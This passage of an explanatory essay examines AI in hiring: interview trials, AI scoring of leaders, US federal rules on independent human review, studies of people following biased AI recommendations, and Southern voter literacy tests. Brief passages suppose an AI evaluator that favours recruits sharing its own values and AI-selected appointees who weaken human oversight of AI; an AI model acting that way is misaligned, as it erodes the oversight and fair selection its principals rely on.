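### Why the AI's interviews led to more offers

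Jabarian and Henkel attribute this to the AI asking its questions more consistently. Human recruiters improvise and skip topics, so what an employer learns about an applicant depends partly on who conducts the interview. The AI followed the guide more closely while still adapting to each person, which Jabarian and Henkel call "controlled variance". Half of its interviews covered ten or more topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. *When Consistency Beats Intelligence*, a summary of the January 2026 version, adds that the AI covered topics in a more regular order.

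Earlier research cited by Jabarian and Henkel found that human interviewers judge talent better when they follow a structure. PSG might have gained some of the same benefit by making its recruiters keep to the guide, but the trial didn't include a group that would show how much.

Recruiters also reviewed their own interviews, while a recruiter who hadn't been on the call reviewed each AI interview. Recruiters gave the AI's applicants higher interview scores, mostly by rating them medium instead of low, and relied more on the language test when deciding on them. They also took about twice as long to review AI interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Part of the improvement might come from a fresh listener paying closer attention. PSG could check this by having recruiters review recordings of one another's interviews.

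These doubts are about what caused the improvement. An employer who copied the whole procedure for similar jobs could still reasonably expect similar results. Jabarian took an unpaid post as PSG's chief AI economist after the study ended, but the researchers had registered the trial in advance, and PSG had no role in the analysis.

The trial provides little evidence about AI scoring. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment research, calls the trial's evidence on outcomes unusually direct but points out that human recruiters kept the authority to evaluate and hire. The jobs also carried little authority, and a month is short even in an industry where up to 60% of workers may leave each year. Jabarian himself thinks today's voice AI best suits structured jobs with many applicants.

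### Recruiters and an AI tool score the same interviews

Avery, Ip and colleagues, economists at Monash University in Australia and elsewhere, tested AI scoring directly in *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026). They advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They randomly invited most applicants to record answers to five set questions, with no interviewer present. Another 94 got a live interview on Zoom, and 667 only had to click a link to confirm their interest.

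Of the applicants who only had to click a link, 85% did so. Of those asked to do a live interview, 68% completed it, compared with 40% of those asked to do a recorded one. The rates were similar among applicants whose CVs scored in the top quarter, with 70% completing the live interview and 40% the recorded one. Women were about five percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, although both were equally likely to click the link.

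Applicants seem to have objected to the recording more than to the AI. Avery and colleagues told some applicants that an AI would score their answers and others that people would. Completion rates differed by only three percentage points, which could be due to chance. In a separate survey of 606 people with relevant skills, those who imagined getting a recorded interview thought the employer had invited more competitors and rated the process as less fair. PSG's applicants had a conversation, so the PSG study doesn't conflict with this one.

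The economists then had both recruiters and an AI tool score 1,019 recorded interviews. Four professional recruiters watched or listened to the answers, and at least one scored each applicant. The AI, a commercial tool that most Fortune 100 companies use, scored written transcripts without access to voices, faces or CVs. Its makers had trained it on more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts. AI and human scores correlated at 0.43, while recruiters who scored the same applicants agreed with one another at 0.66.

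The AI tool gave women and applicants from underrepresented racial groups higher scores than the recruiters did, which changed who would have been shortlisted.

| Group | All applicants scored | Recruiters' top quarter | AI tool's top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 59% | 63% | 48% |
| Underrepresented racial groups (mostly Black and Hispanic) | 32% | 30% | 37% |

The AI's shortlist is more diverse, but the recruiters' is closer to the mix of people who applied. Neither fact shows which scores are fairer. The recruiters may have reacted to voices and faces, or the AI may give higher scores to a way of answering that is more common in some groups. Avery and colleagues found that the scores predicted later success about equally well for each group. But as with the army's Beta test, that doesn't rule out a bias against a whole group.

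To see what the scores predicted, the economists looked up the applicants on LinkedIn about a year later and found around 80% of them. Because they followed people regardless of score, they largely avoided the selective labels problem. About 44% had a new job or role. Applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were about 7 percentage points more likely to have one, compared with 4 points for the same difference in recruiters' scores. The AI's scores also better predicted which unemployed applicants found work and which applicants held senior posts.

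Avery and colleagues overstate the AI's advantage when they call its predictions substantially better. They had preregistered two outcomes, new jobs and finding work, and for both the difference between the AI and the recruiters was significant only at the 10% level. The AI's clearest advantage was in predicting seniority, which they had not preregistered. Both sets of scores were weak predictors. The AI's scores explained about 2% of the variation in who got a new job and the recruiters' scores explained 0.6%, equivalent to correlations of about 0.14 and 0.08. An automated CV score predicted nearly as well as the AI interview score.

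Getting a new job is also an imperfect sign of competence. By this measure, someone who stays in a good job counts as a failure, while someone who moves has usually impressed another interviewer but not yet shown that they can do the new job well. The study also doesn't rule out that some of the employers who later hired these applicants used the same popular AI tool, in which case its scores could have helped cause the successes they predicted.

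The evidence on *why* recruiters did worse is more persuasive. Their scores for later answers correlated above 0.80 with their score for the first, compared with about 0.5 for the AI, and added almost nothing to their predictions. They seem to have formed an impression early and kept it. Although applicants came up in random order, the recruiters' scores also drifted over the day and predicted less well in the evening.

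A tool trained on many experts' ratings can avoid these problems because one expert's tiredness or hasty first impression mostly cancels out against the others' ratings. But a bias that most of the ratings share remains, as it did in Brigham's averages of army scores.

### Scoring leaders from 33 million words

Companies often choose leaders through assessment centers, where trained psychologists rate candidates on simulated business problems. *Use of artificial intelligence in leadership competency development and selection* (2026), by Pieter Viljoen Bronkhorst and Jurgen Becker, describes an attempt to give part of this work to AI. Dolan (2026) reported on it in June in *Can an algorithm judge a future leader?* Bronkhorst also works for Evalex Talent Solutions, which sells assessments.

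Bronkhorst and Becker started with written answers from 15,411 applicants for leadership roles at 283 companies in 38 countries between 2012 and 2021. Each applicant had written about 2,200 words on some 20 scenarios, for a total of about 33 million words. An algorithm found 38 groups of words and ideas that tended to occur together in the text. Psychologists reviewed the groups and gave them names such as "strategic thinking" and "understanding emotions". Human experts then labeled examples of each competency, and the model learned to find more. About 92% of the passages it picked out were correct matches, and it found about 91% of the passages it should have.

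The researchers then tested the model on three new samples. In the largest, which covered 1,168 applicants at 52 organizations, its scores correlated at 0.63 with those of three assessors who each had more than 30 years' experience. Correlations across the samples ranged from 0.63 to 0.73. At that level, the model can pick out many of the same strong candidates as the assessors, but replacing an assessor with it would change some results. The model also used more of the rating scale, which helps to separate candidates only if the additional differences are real.

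Human ratings aren't a very reliable standard either. King's College London's *Helping to make HR evaluations clearer and more meaningful for employees* reports an average reliability of only 0.38 when assessors scored separate competencies, compared with 0.91 when they scored whole exercises. A model trained on expert labels for competencies may therefore copy distinctions that human assessors don't make consistently.

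The scores also correlated with career outcomes at 0.51 to 0.54, which is high for a selection test. But at least one check used only 80 leaders, all at an international manufacturing company. With a sample that small, a correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true value from about 0.33 to 0.66.

The paper's abstract gives no results by sex, race or first language. Those results are important because candidates in 38 countries take the test in writing, and a fluent writer may look like a better strategist. The training answers date from before most people had access to chatbots. Candidates can now have a chatbot write their answers, which would make the scores less informative and could skew them if the AI evaluator favors its own writing.

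### When promotions confirm the scores that caused them

Career progress is an unreliable criterion for a leadership test if a company uses assessors' scores to decide whom to promote, even though companies presumably try to promote their better leaders. The scores will predict promotion even if they have nothing to do with leadership, and so will a model that imitates the assessors.

Suppose a company's assessors like confident writing, and that confident writing has nothing to do with leading well. The company relies heavily on their scores when it promotes people, so the scores correlate with promotion at 0.8. A model trained on the assessors' past ratings produces scores that correlate with theirs at 0.63, the figure from Bronkhorst and Becker's largest sample. If the model's scores have no other connection with promotion, they will correlate with it at 0.63 × 0.8, or about 0.50. A model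 that doesn't measure leadership ability could therefore predict promotion almost as well as Bronkhorst and Becker's model.

This calculation shows only that a correlation of about 0.5 doesn't prove that a model can recognize good leaders. If the career progress came before the assessment, the scores couldn't have caused it, but people who have already risen have had more practice at answering business problems the way senior managers do. The managers who promoted them may also share the assessors' idea of what a leader sounds like. The army psychologists faced a similar problem when they judged parts of Alpha by how well those parts separated officers from enlisted men.

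A company can remove the direct influence by hiding the scores from everyone who decides on promotions until the study ends. To address shared preferences, it needs outcomes that don't depend on managers' opinions. For example, it could move each leader at random among several teams and compare how the teams perform.

### From call centers to posts of authority

For entry-level jobs with a structured interview, the evidence supports letting an AI ask the questions while people decide. For the technology jobs in the Monash experiment, AI scores predicted later careers at least as well as a recruiter's, though neither predicted much. When assessing leaders, AI can reproduce much of what experienced assessors would conclude, probably at lower cost, but this doesn't show that the candidates it favors lead better.

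A post of authority differs from a call-center job in ways that matter for testing. An inspector or a judge can do serious harm for years without leaving the job or missing a target. The people best placed to notice may be subordinates who are afraid to complain. Such posts are also far rarer, so a trial couldn't rely on tens of thousands of applicants.

Researchers could still learn a lot from a small trial. In the invented example of an evaluator that gives some weight to its own values, about 80% of recruits leaned toward those values instead of 50%. A trial comparing about 40 recruits chosen by that evaluator with 40 chosen by a pure test of competence would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift that large. Detecting the loss of competence would take about 115 recruits in each group, even with a perfect measure of competence. The shift in values is therefore easier to detect, but only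 if researchers decide beforehand which values to measure and measure them without using the evaluator.

A trial should randomly assign candidates to AI or human evaluation and follow appointees for several years. Independent experts could recheck a sample of the appointees' decisions without knowing whether an AI or a human had selected each appointee. Researchers would also need to count successful appeals and ask subordinates in confidence whether they can report bad news. To learn about wrongful rejections, researchers could appoint a few randomly chosen candidates from just below the cut-off, with closer supervision at first.

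If the post includes overseeing AI, the trial also has to measure whether appointees catch the AI's mistakes. Researchers could give them practice files containing AI recommendations, some deliberately wrong, and count how many errors each person finds. If appointees selected by an AI evaluator found fewer errors than those selected by people, selecting leaders with AI would be weakening human oversight of AI, even if those appointees did well at everything else.

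## AI in US federal hiring and the rule of independent human review

The US government employs nearly two million civilians, many of whom can inspect, fine, license or refuse other people. In August 2026 its personnel agency, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), advised every department to use AI throughout the hiring process. OPM thinks most of these uses need no special safeguards as long as an official independently reviews the evidence about each applicant. The value of that review depends on whether officials who have seen an AI's recommendation still judge for themselves.

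### The examination the government gave up

American law on hiring tests goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971. Duke Power had kept Black workers at a North Carolina power plant in its lowest-paid department. On the day in 1965 when a federal ban on job discrimination took effect, the company added two general aptitude tests to the high school diploma it already required for better jobs. One was the Wonderlic, a short intelligence test derived from the work of Arthur Otis, who had helped create Army Alpha. Duke Power hadn't checked whether its requirements were related to the work, and white employees hired before the diploma requirement were doing well without one. The Court ruled that if a test excludes one racial group much more than another, the employer must show that the test is related to the job, even if nobody meant to discriminate.

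Applicants soon challenged the federal government's own test on similar grounds. From 1974, applicants to any of about 118 professional and administrative occupations took the Professional and Administrative Career Examination, or PACE. In 1978 about 42% of white test-takers passed, compared with 13% of Hispanic and 5% of Black test-takers. Different pass rates don't prove measurement bias. Government psychologists had found that PACE scores predicted performance in some of the jobs, but they had studied only a handful of the 118. Angel Luevano and other applicants sued in 1979. The government settled in 1981 and promised, in the court-enforced Luevano consent decree, to phase out PACE and develop separate tests for individual occupations.

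OPM abolished PACE in 1982 and let agencies fill these jobs without a written test. It introduced six new examinations in 1990, but agencies seldom used them, preferring quicker routes such as a program for graduates with high grades. Later, many applicants rated their own experience on a questionnaire, which favors people who overrate themselves. For many jobs, the government had replaced a test that had large group differences and some evidence of validity with a method that had smaller group differences but probably measured competence less well.

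The decree ended in August 2025, after the Justice Department moved to terminate it. Job-relatedness is still a legal requirement because Congress wrote the *Griggs* rule into statute in 1991, but President Trump told agencies in April 2025 to give its enforcement low priority. Agencies can now look for a new way to score large numbers of applicants, and AI is the cheapest one available.

### When AI counts as high-impact

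The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for AI in federal agencies. Its April 2025 memo, M-25-21, requires special safeguards only for "high-impact" AI. An AI system is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to things like employment. The memo's list of definitions does not include "principal basis".

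OMB also lists purposes for which it presumes AI to be high-impact. One is deciding the terms of federal employment, including screening, hiring, pay and promotion. A model that scores applicants is therefore presumed to be high-impact, and the agency using it has to provide seven safeguards.

| Safeguard | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test the tool in a way that reflects real use, and plan for the risks |
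| Impact assessment | Document the tool's purpose, data, costs and effects on civil rights, have an uninvolved reviewer in the agency check the assessment, and have someone sign to accept the risk |
| Monitoring | Keep looking for harmful effects and changes in performance |
| Training | Train and assess the people who act on the tool's output |
| Human oversight | Make people accountable for the tool and able to intervene |
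| Appeals | Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate |

An agency that doesn't comply must stop using the tool. Its chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or hinder critical work.

An agency can also rebut the presumption by having an official explain in writing to the chief AI officer why the AI's output isn't a principal basis for the decision, and by publishing a summary. M-25-21 then requires none of the seven safeguards.

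*Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) explains that the Biden administration's rules had the same loophole, since they also covered only AI that served as a principal basis for a decision. But they set stricter requirements for the AI they did cover. Agencies had to look for discrimination and reduce it, notify the people affected and let them opt out. M-25-21 relies more on appeals after a decision has been made.

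### What counts as independent review

On August 27, 2026, OPM director Scott Kupor told agencies how to apply the rule to hiring. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, argues that AI is generally not a principal basis for a decision when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. The official's own review has to justify the decision, so just having a person involved isn't enough.

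Suppose a job requires two years of accounting experience, and an AI finds and summarizes the relevant lines in an applicant's résumé. If an official then reads the whole application and decides from it whether the applicant qualifies, Kupor would typically not call the AI high-impact. If the AI scores applicants, each score must also trace back to the agency's scoring guide and the applicant's own answers, so that an official can confirm that the guide leads to that score.

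Kupor requires an agency to treat an AI as high-impact if officials in practice approve its results without looking at the underlying record, even if the agency's procedure includes a review step. The same applies if an official rejects someone for reasons that merely restate the AI's. An AI that is the only scorer, with no reviewable basis for its scores, probably counts as high-impact even if a person certifies the result. Agencies must also validate AI-drafted interview questions and scoring guides against the duties of the job before using them.

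On paper this standard is demanding, and it rules out review that consists of clicking "approve". It also has gaps. Kupor wants officials to consider the entire application, but he allows them to review "in summary form" how a score came about, and he asks agencies to establish the accuracy of résumé screening partly by sampling. A busy agency could take this as permission to check a few files and trust the rest.

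A language model's score is also hard to trace. An official can check whether a quoted passage supports a score of 4 out of 5, but the model may not have based the score on that passage, and the official can't tell from a single file whether the model scores similar applicants alike.

The agency that wants to use the tool also decides whether the tool is high-impact. Its chief AI officer can overrule that decision, but OMB also makes that officer responsible for promoting AI. Langevin adds that some of these officers have technical staff while others combine the role with unrelated duties. OMB can ask to see any determination, and OPM plans to cover AI when it inspects agencies' hiring.

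The largest gap is that an agency can avoid the safeguards by relying on its reviewing officials' independence, even though those safeguards include the training, assessment and monitoring that would show whether the officials are independent. Kupor's sample wording for agencies refers to testing and monitoring, and under it agencies are to reconsider if an audit finds that the review isn't working. But M-25-21 no longer requires them to carry out such an audit.

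Either way, agencies must still base their assessments on a job analysis, apply veterans' preference correctly, accommodate disabled applicants, protect applicants' data and keep records that others can audit. Rejected applicants keep whatever rights to reconsideration they already had.

### Faster hiring and the objections

OPM's main argument for using AI in hiring is speed. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, according to Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, he blames incentives for the slow adoption of AI. A personnel officer who tries something new risks accusations of misuse, while other people in the agency benefit from faster hiring. Many agencies had therefore assumed that any AI used in hiring was high-impact, which Starr calls overly cautious.

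This complaint is reasonable, because applicants who wait three months may take another job, and those with other offers are often the ones an agency most wants. Excessive caution does harm that nobody gets blamed for. But OPM's target is 80 days, only a week less than the current average of 87, and Starr doesn't break that average down by stage. If agencies spend most of that time on background checks and paperwork after choosing someone, faster screening will save little time.

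In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, considers the guidance generally a positive step because agencies now have clear instructions. But Anex-Ries worries that a tool can strongly affect an outcome without counting as high-impact. The most striking example, for Anex-Ries, is that AI may summarize candidates and make recommendations about them without triggering the safeguards, even though this will obviously influence who gets the job. Several agencies had already reasoned this way about other AI tools.

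OMB's own description of risk supports the objection. In M-25-21, OMB recognizes that AI can create risks even when it "merely informs" a decision or a person oversees it, yet the memo's safeguards depend on whether the AI is a principal basis for the decision. The two sides disagree less than they seem to about how to treat high-impact tools, since Kupor and Anex-Ries both point out that agencies can still use them. Leaving the presumption in place would therefore mean providing testing, monitoring and appeals, which seems a modest burden for a tool that may screen thousands of people.

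### AI interviews for the Tech Force

OPM chose to test AI interviews first in the Tech Force, a program that places early-career technologists in federal agencies for two years. CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say* describes the pilot, which officials expected to begin in early September 2026. An AI agent on CodeSignal, a commercial platform for assessing job applicants, asks a standard set of questions. It records the answers and summarizes them for hiring managers, who then evaluate the candidates.

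The division of labor resembles that in the call-center trial in the Philippines, where an AI asked the questions and people judged the applicants. But some Tech Force recruits will help agencies build and choose AI systems, so their judgment about AI matters more than a call-center worker's.

Independent review also takes a lot of time here, because the reviewer has to go back to the interview itself. Listening to a 15-minute recording takes about as long as conducting the interview would have. Reading a transcript is quicker, but a manager with 50 candidates will be tempted to read only the summaries. If the manager does that, the AI would probably be a principal basis for the decision by Kupor's standard.

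The interviews might be exempt from the seven safeguards for a while, because OMB exempts pilots that are limited in scale and duration, are approved by the agency's chief AI officer, and let people opt in or out where possible. The agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable. The exemption makes sense if the agency uses the pilot to collect evidence, for instance by having managers judge some candidates from the full recording and others from the summary alone.

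No such evidence seems to be public yet. On November 17, 2026, Kupor said that about 500 Tech Force engineers were at work, half the goal of 1,000 for the first cohort, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). In June the number was about 60. The increase can't be credited to the AI interviews, because the total includes people hired before the interviews began.

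An AI interviewer would not fix two problems that officials have described. Dawn Zimmer, the Department of Energy's chief information officer, complained of lengthy onboarding, and another official, Pete Waterman, wrote that veterans' preference had made hiring for the program difficult. The program's earlier figures also suggest that interviews were not the main obstacle, since in May it had hired roughly 200 people but only 10 had started work.

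### How people respond to a biased recommendation

Kupor's rule assumes that an official can see an AI's recommendation and still judge independently. Researchers at the University of Washington and Indiana University tested something close to this in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). They asked 528 Americans recruited online to screen résumés for 16 occupations.

Each task presented a job and five male candidates. Two candidates were White, and two were from one other group, either Black, Hispanic or Asian. These four were about equally qualified, which 40 other people had confirmed by rating their work histories. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Participants had four minutes to choose three people to interview, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

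Participants did the first task without AI. In the next three, they saw AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. The researchers invented the recommendations, but set the moderate bias at levels they had measured in three real language models, or at the same levels in the opposite direction. The results for the eight high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager, were as follows.

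| AI recommendations | Share of recommendations favoring White candidates | Probability that a participant chose mostly White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias toward White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias toward White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

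People treated the groups equally when they had no AI recommendations. When the recommendations were moderately biased, people reproduced the bias almost exactly, and they resisted a little only when the bias was total. Participants with hiring experience did no better. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor largely followed them when the AI recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs.

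Taking a test of unconscious bias beforehand seemed to shift choices by about 13% toward candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

The four main candidates in the experiment were about equally good, so following the AI didn't mean choosing a worse one. The results show that people let an AI break a tie, which is sensible if they have no reason to distrust it, but they don't show that people would accept a worse candidate because an AI recommended one. The participants also had little at stake. In 15% of the tasks they chose the unqualified candidate, and the researchers had to exclude those results, along with others affected by a mistake in the recommendations.

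Still, Kupor's rule has a weakness when candidates are tied, as they often are near a cut-off. Suppose an official reviews 200 pairs of equally qualified finalists and follows a biased AI each time. The official can read both applications in each pair in full and give honest reasons for the choice, drawn entirely from the record. Every decision passes the test of independent justification, yet the AI has determined the pattern, and only someone who looks at all 200 decisions together would notice. Kupor does recommend that agencies use AI to look for such patterns in completed hiring, but M-25-21 doesn't require anyone to monitor the effects of a tool that isn't high-impact.

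Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that policies calling for a "human in the loop" fall short because people can't adequately identify and correct AI bias. That goes somewhat beyond its evidence, since participants had less than a minute per résumé and didn't know that the study was about bias. A trained official with ten minutes and a duty to give written reasons might do better.

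Recruiters in Denmark did better, at least by one measure of fairness. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, where recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact. Since 2023, an AI has first offered them a list of suggestions, which they can examine or skip before searching for themselves. Kaya and Bogers measured whether qualified men and women had the same chance of being on each list. The AI's lists were the least fair, those recruiters made without the AI were fairer, and those they made by examining the AI's list and then running their own search were the fairest.

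Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to look at the suggestions, partly according to how hard the job seemed to fill. Because that choice wasn't randomized, the vacancies themselves may explain some of the difference. The system also hid candidates' names, photos and gender, which Wilson's participants could read or infer. The measure is gender balance, since Jobindex doesn't learn who gets hired.

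Wilson's participants could only accept or reject what they were shown, while the Danish recruiters had their own way of finding candidates and viewed an average of 106 CVs per vacancy. This difference may matter a great deal for federal hiring, because a reviewer needs a source of evidence beyond the AI's shortlist to discover people the AI missed.

Better AI may also make reviewers less careful. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when given high-quality AI, a pattern called "falling asleep at the wheel". If this pattern is general, independent review will be weakest where the AI is usually right, which is also where its remaining mistakes are hardest to spot.

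Independent reviewers can also make hiring decisions worse, for example by rejecting a sound recommendation on a hunch. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a 2018 study of 15 service companies by Hoffman and colleagues, in which managers who more often appeared to overrule a hiring test ended up with worse hires. The paper therefore suggests comparing people working alone, people who see only an AI's prediction, and people who also see the evidence behind it. Federal agencies hire enough people to run that experiment.

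### The time it takes to read 22 million applications

The federal government receives about 22 million job applications a year, according to an earlier official figure. Independently reviewing each one for ten minutes would take 22 million × 10 / 60, or about 3.7 million hours. The table compares this with two faster paces, assuming that a full-time reviewer spends all 2,080 working hours a year on applications.

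| Time per application | Hours a year | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 3.7 million | 1,760 |
| 48 seconds, as in Wilson's experiment | 290,000 | 140 |
| Twelve seconds, as at Purdue | 73,000 | 35 |

Ten minutes is a guess, and many applications need less. A reviewer can reject an application in seconds if a document is missing or the applicant lacks the required citizenship. But applicants can now use AI to apply for more jobs, so the total may grow.

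Reading everything properly would take less than 0.1% of the federal workforce, so it is feasible, but AI would then save little work. An agency that adopts AI to cut its workload will want its officials to spend less than ten minutes on each review. A review stops being independent somewhere between ten minutes and twelve seconds, and Kupor gives no minimum time.

One compromise is to let AI decide only the order in which people read applications. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) describes such a tool for academic hiring, where a single post can attract well over a hundred applications. The committee still reads every file and makes every decision, but it sees the promising ones first. The order can still influence the result, because the committee is tired by the time it reaches the last files, but alphabetical order has the same effect with less justification. This arrangement is attractive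 for a hundred applications. If there are ten thousand, the committee will probably stop before the end, and the AI's ranking will then determine which applications nobody reads.

Agencies could also use their limited time to review a random sample of applications thoroughly. The 73,000 hours needed to glance at every application for twelve seconds would allow a full ten-minute review of one in fifty. If officials read the sample without seeing the AI's output, the agency would learn how often the AI disagrees with an independent judgment, and whether the disagreements are concentrated among particular kinds of applicant. An agency with 10,000 applications would review 200. If officials disagreed with the AI on 10% of these, the rate of disagreement across all 10,000 would probably be between 6% and 14%.

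Rereading a sample of applications wouldn't help applicants outside the sample whom the AI wrongly rejects. It also wouldn't meet Kupor's condition that an official justify each decision from the record, so the agency would have to keep the high-impact safeguards. But unlike millions of twelve-second reviews, it would produce evidence about the AI.

### The European approach

Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a tool's risk classification starts with its purpose. The Act lists AI that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, and an employer can't take a tool off the list merely by having someone review its results. The law exempts tools that do only a narrow or preparatory task without materially influencing the decision, but it doesn't exempt tools that profile people, and scoring applicants almost always involves profiling.

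In Europe, employers must have people oversee such a tool, and those people must have the necessary competence, training and authority. Suppliers must design the tool so that overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, and override it. Employers must also tell applicants that they are using it. In the United States, by contrast, an agency that relies on human reviewers can escape the duty to train and assess them.

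The European duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU agreed during 2026 to postpone them to December 2, 2027. Until then, mostly older rules apply to European employers, including data protection law that restricts fully automated decisions. By contrast, OMB's safeguards have applied since April 2026 to any federal tool that remains high-impact.

The European law does not guarantee that oversight works either. Wilson's participants often followed recommendations they considered poor, so people may over-rely on AI even when they know about the temptation. A regulator could instead ask employers for results, such as the share of planted errors their overseers catch.

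### An essay on the president's policies

Human review is supposed to stop an AI's preferences from deciding who gets a job, but it can't stop preferences that the employer has put into the application. In May 2025 the administration's Merit Hiring Plan introduced four short essays for applicants to most white-collar federal jobs. One asked how they would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities, and invited them to name one or two that were significant to them.

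Federal employee unions sued in November 2025, arguing that the question tests political loyalty and violates the constitutional right to free speech, because applicants who disagree with the president must pretend to agree or risk losing the job. Even an optional question can have this effect if the people hiring can see who left it blank.

OPM denies that the essay is a loyalty test. Career officials must carry out the lawful policies of whichever president the voters elect, and the question lets applicants show that they understand those policies and can help implement them. OPM has told agencies not to use the answers as an ideological test or disqualify people who skip the question.

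Both sides have a point about competence. Someone who will draft energy regulations needs to know the president's energy policy, and nearly every government job requires willingness to carry out lawful instructions. But in the essay, applicants say which policies are significant to them, which is closer to enthusiasm than to willingness. It's hard to see what enthusiasm for an executive order shows about the competence of a nurse in a veterans' hospital. Agencies could instead ask applicants how they would carry out a lawful policy they thought mistaken. That question would test the same duty under any president, and people of any party could answer it well.

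AI could increase the essay's influence without anyone intending it. Kupor wants officials to consider the entire application, but if a model summarizes it, they may read that one candidate is committed to the agency's priorities and another gave no answer. Applicants have to certify that they wrote their essays without AI. OPM could find out whether the question affects hiring by comparing equally qualified applicants who answered it with those who left it blank. A better test would be to hide the answers from reviewers in a random half of vacancies and see whether different people get the jobs.

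## Tests for political power, from voter literacy tests to screening leaders

Political questions on a job application affect who carries out a government's policies, while a test for voters affects who can vote that government out. Several Southern US states tested voters for decades, mostly to keep Black citizens from the polls. Some philosophers still think a fairer test would produce better government, and others want to test candidates for high office.

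### How Louisiana's registrars chose the voters

Starting in 1890, seven Southern states required voters to be able to read and write. This worked as a racial barrier because, according to the 1966 Supreme Court ruling in *South Carolina v. Katzenbach*, more than two-thirds of Black adults in each of these states were illiterate in 1890, compared with less than a quarter of white adults. To keep illiterate white men on the rolls, the states let people qualify in other ways, such as owning property, having "good character" or being able to "understand" a legal passage.

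In 1898, about 44% of Louisiana's registered voters were Black. That year the state set new requirements for voting but exempted men who could have voted before 1867, along with their sons and grandsons. The Supreme Court struck down a similar "grandfather clause" in 1915, and in 1921 Louisiana replaced its own with a rule requiring applicants to give "a reasonable interpretation" of any section of the state or federal constitution. Registrars seldom used this test at first, because the Democratic Party let only white people vote in its primary, the only election that mattered. After the Supreme Court banned white primaries in 1944, the Black share of the state's registered voters rose from under 1% to 15%. In the mid-1950s, at least 21 of the state's 64 parishes (counties) began using the test.

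In *United States v. Louisiana* (1963), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana described how segregationist groups called Citizens' Councils then challenged the registrations of Black voters, and registrars struck those voters from the rolls. To register again, they had to pass the interpretation test. White voters had registered under the same easy rules, but most never took the test because hardly anyone challenged their registrations.

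The registrar also chose the passage. The state constitution had 443 sections and filled 600 pages. Some registrars opened the book at random, while others used sets of cards. A Citizens' Council had picked the sections for one of these sets. White applicants more often got sections they could answer with a stock phrase like "freedom of religion", while Black applicants got sections on subjects like taxes.

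Nobody had defined a reasonable interpretation. One registrar accepted "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH" from a white applicant. A Black applicant failed despite correctly explaining the limit on taxing out-of-state owners' railroad cars. Another recalled the registrar conceding that an answer was right but "it wasn't like she wanted me to say it". Some white applicants saw cards with sample answers, and one signed the sample card by mistake. Most of the tests were oral, so courts had no written answers to check.

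In the 21 parishes, the number of registered Black voters fell from 25,361 to 10,351, while white registration hardly changed. At the end of 1962, 66.1% of white adults there were registered, compared with 8.6% of Black adults.

In March 1965, the Supreme Court upheld the district court's ban on Louisiana's test in *Louisiana v. United States*. Justice Hugo Black wrote in the opinion, "This is not a test but a trap." Registrars had turned away Black applicants who were better educated than the registrars themselves, and the state admitted that the law gave registrars no definite standards.

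By then Louisiana had a new test. An applicant drew one of ten cards, each with six multiple-choice questions that anyone could have marked fairly, and had to answer four correctly. The Court did not rule on whether this test was lawful, but it barred officials in the 21 parishes from giving it to anyone who had been eligible to register while the old test was in use, unless every voter there registered again. Otherwise, white voters who had never taken any test would have stayed on the rolls, while Black citizens whom registrars had kept out would have had to pass the new one.

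Lawsuits alone achieved little. Preparing one could take 6,000 hours. In the Alabama county that includes Selma, four years of litigation raised the number of registered Black voters from 156 to 383, out of about 15,000 Black adults. When a court ordered registrars in one Mississippi county to give Black applicants the help they had always given white applicants, the state legislature required all applicants to complete the application form without help or error.

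The Voting Rights Act of August 1965 suspended the tests in any state or county that had used one and where fewer than half of adults had registered or voted in 1964. It also let the federal government send examiners to register voters. The table compares the attorney general's estimates from before the Act with later figures from the US Commission on Civil Rights.

| State | Black adults registered in the 1950s | Shortly before the Act | In 1967 |
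|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 14.2% (1958) | 19.4% | about 52% |
| Louisiana | 31.7% (1956) | 31.8% | about 59% |
| Mississippi | 4.4% (1954) | 6.4% | about 60% |

Suspending literacy tests doesn't explain the whole rise in Black voter registration, since civil rights groups were also running registration drives and federal examiners were replacing hostile registrars. But Louisiana's Black registration rate had risen by only a tenth of a percentage point in the nine years before the Voting Rights Act.

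### A poor measure and an examiner with a stake

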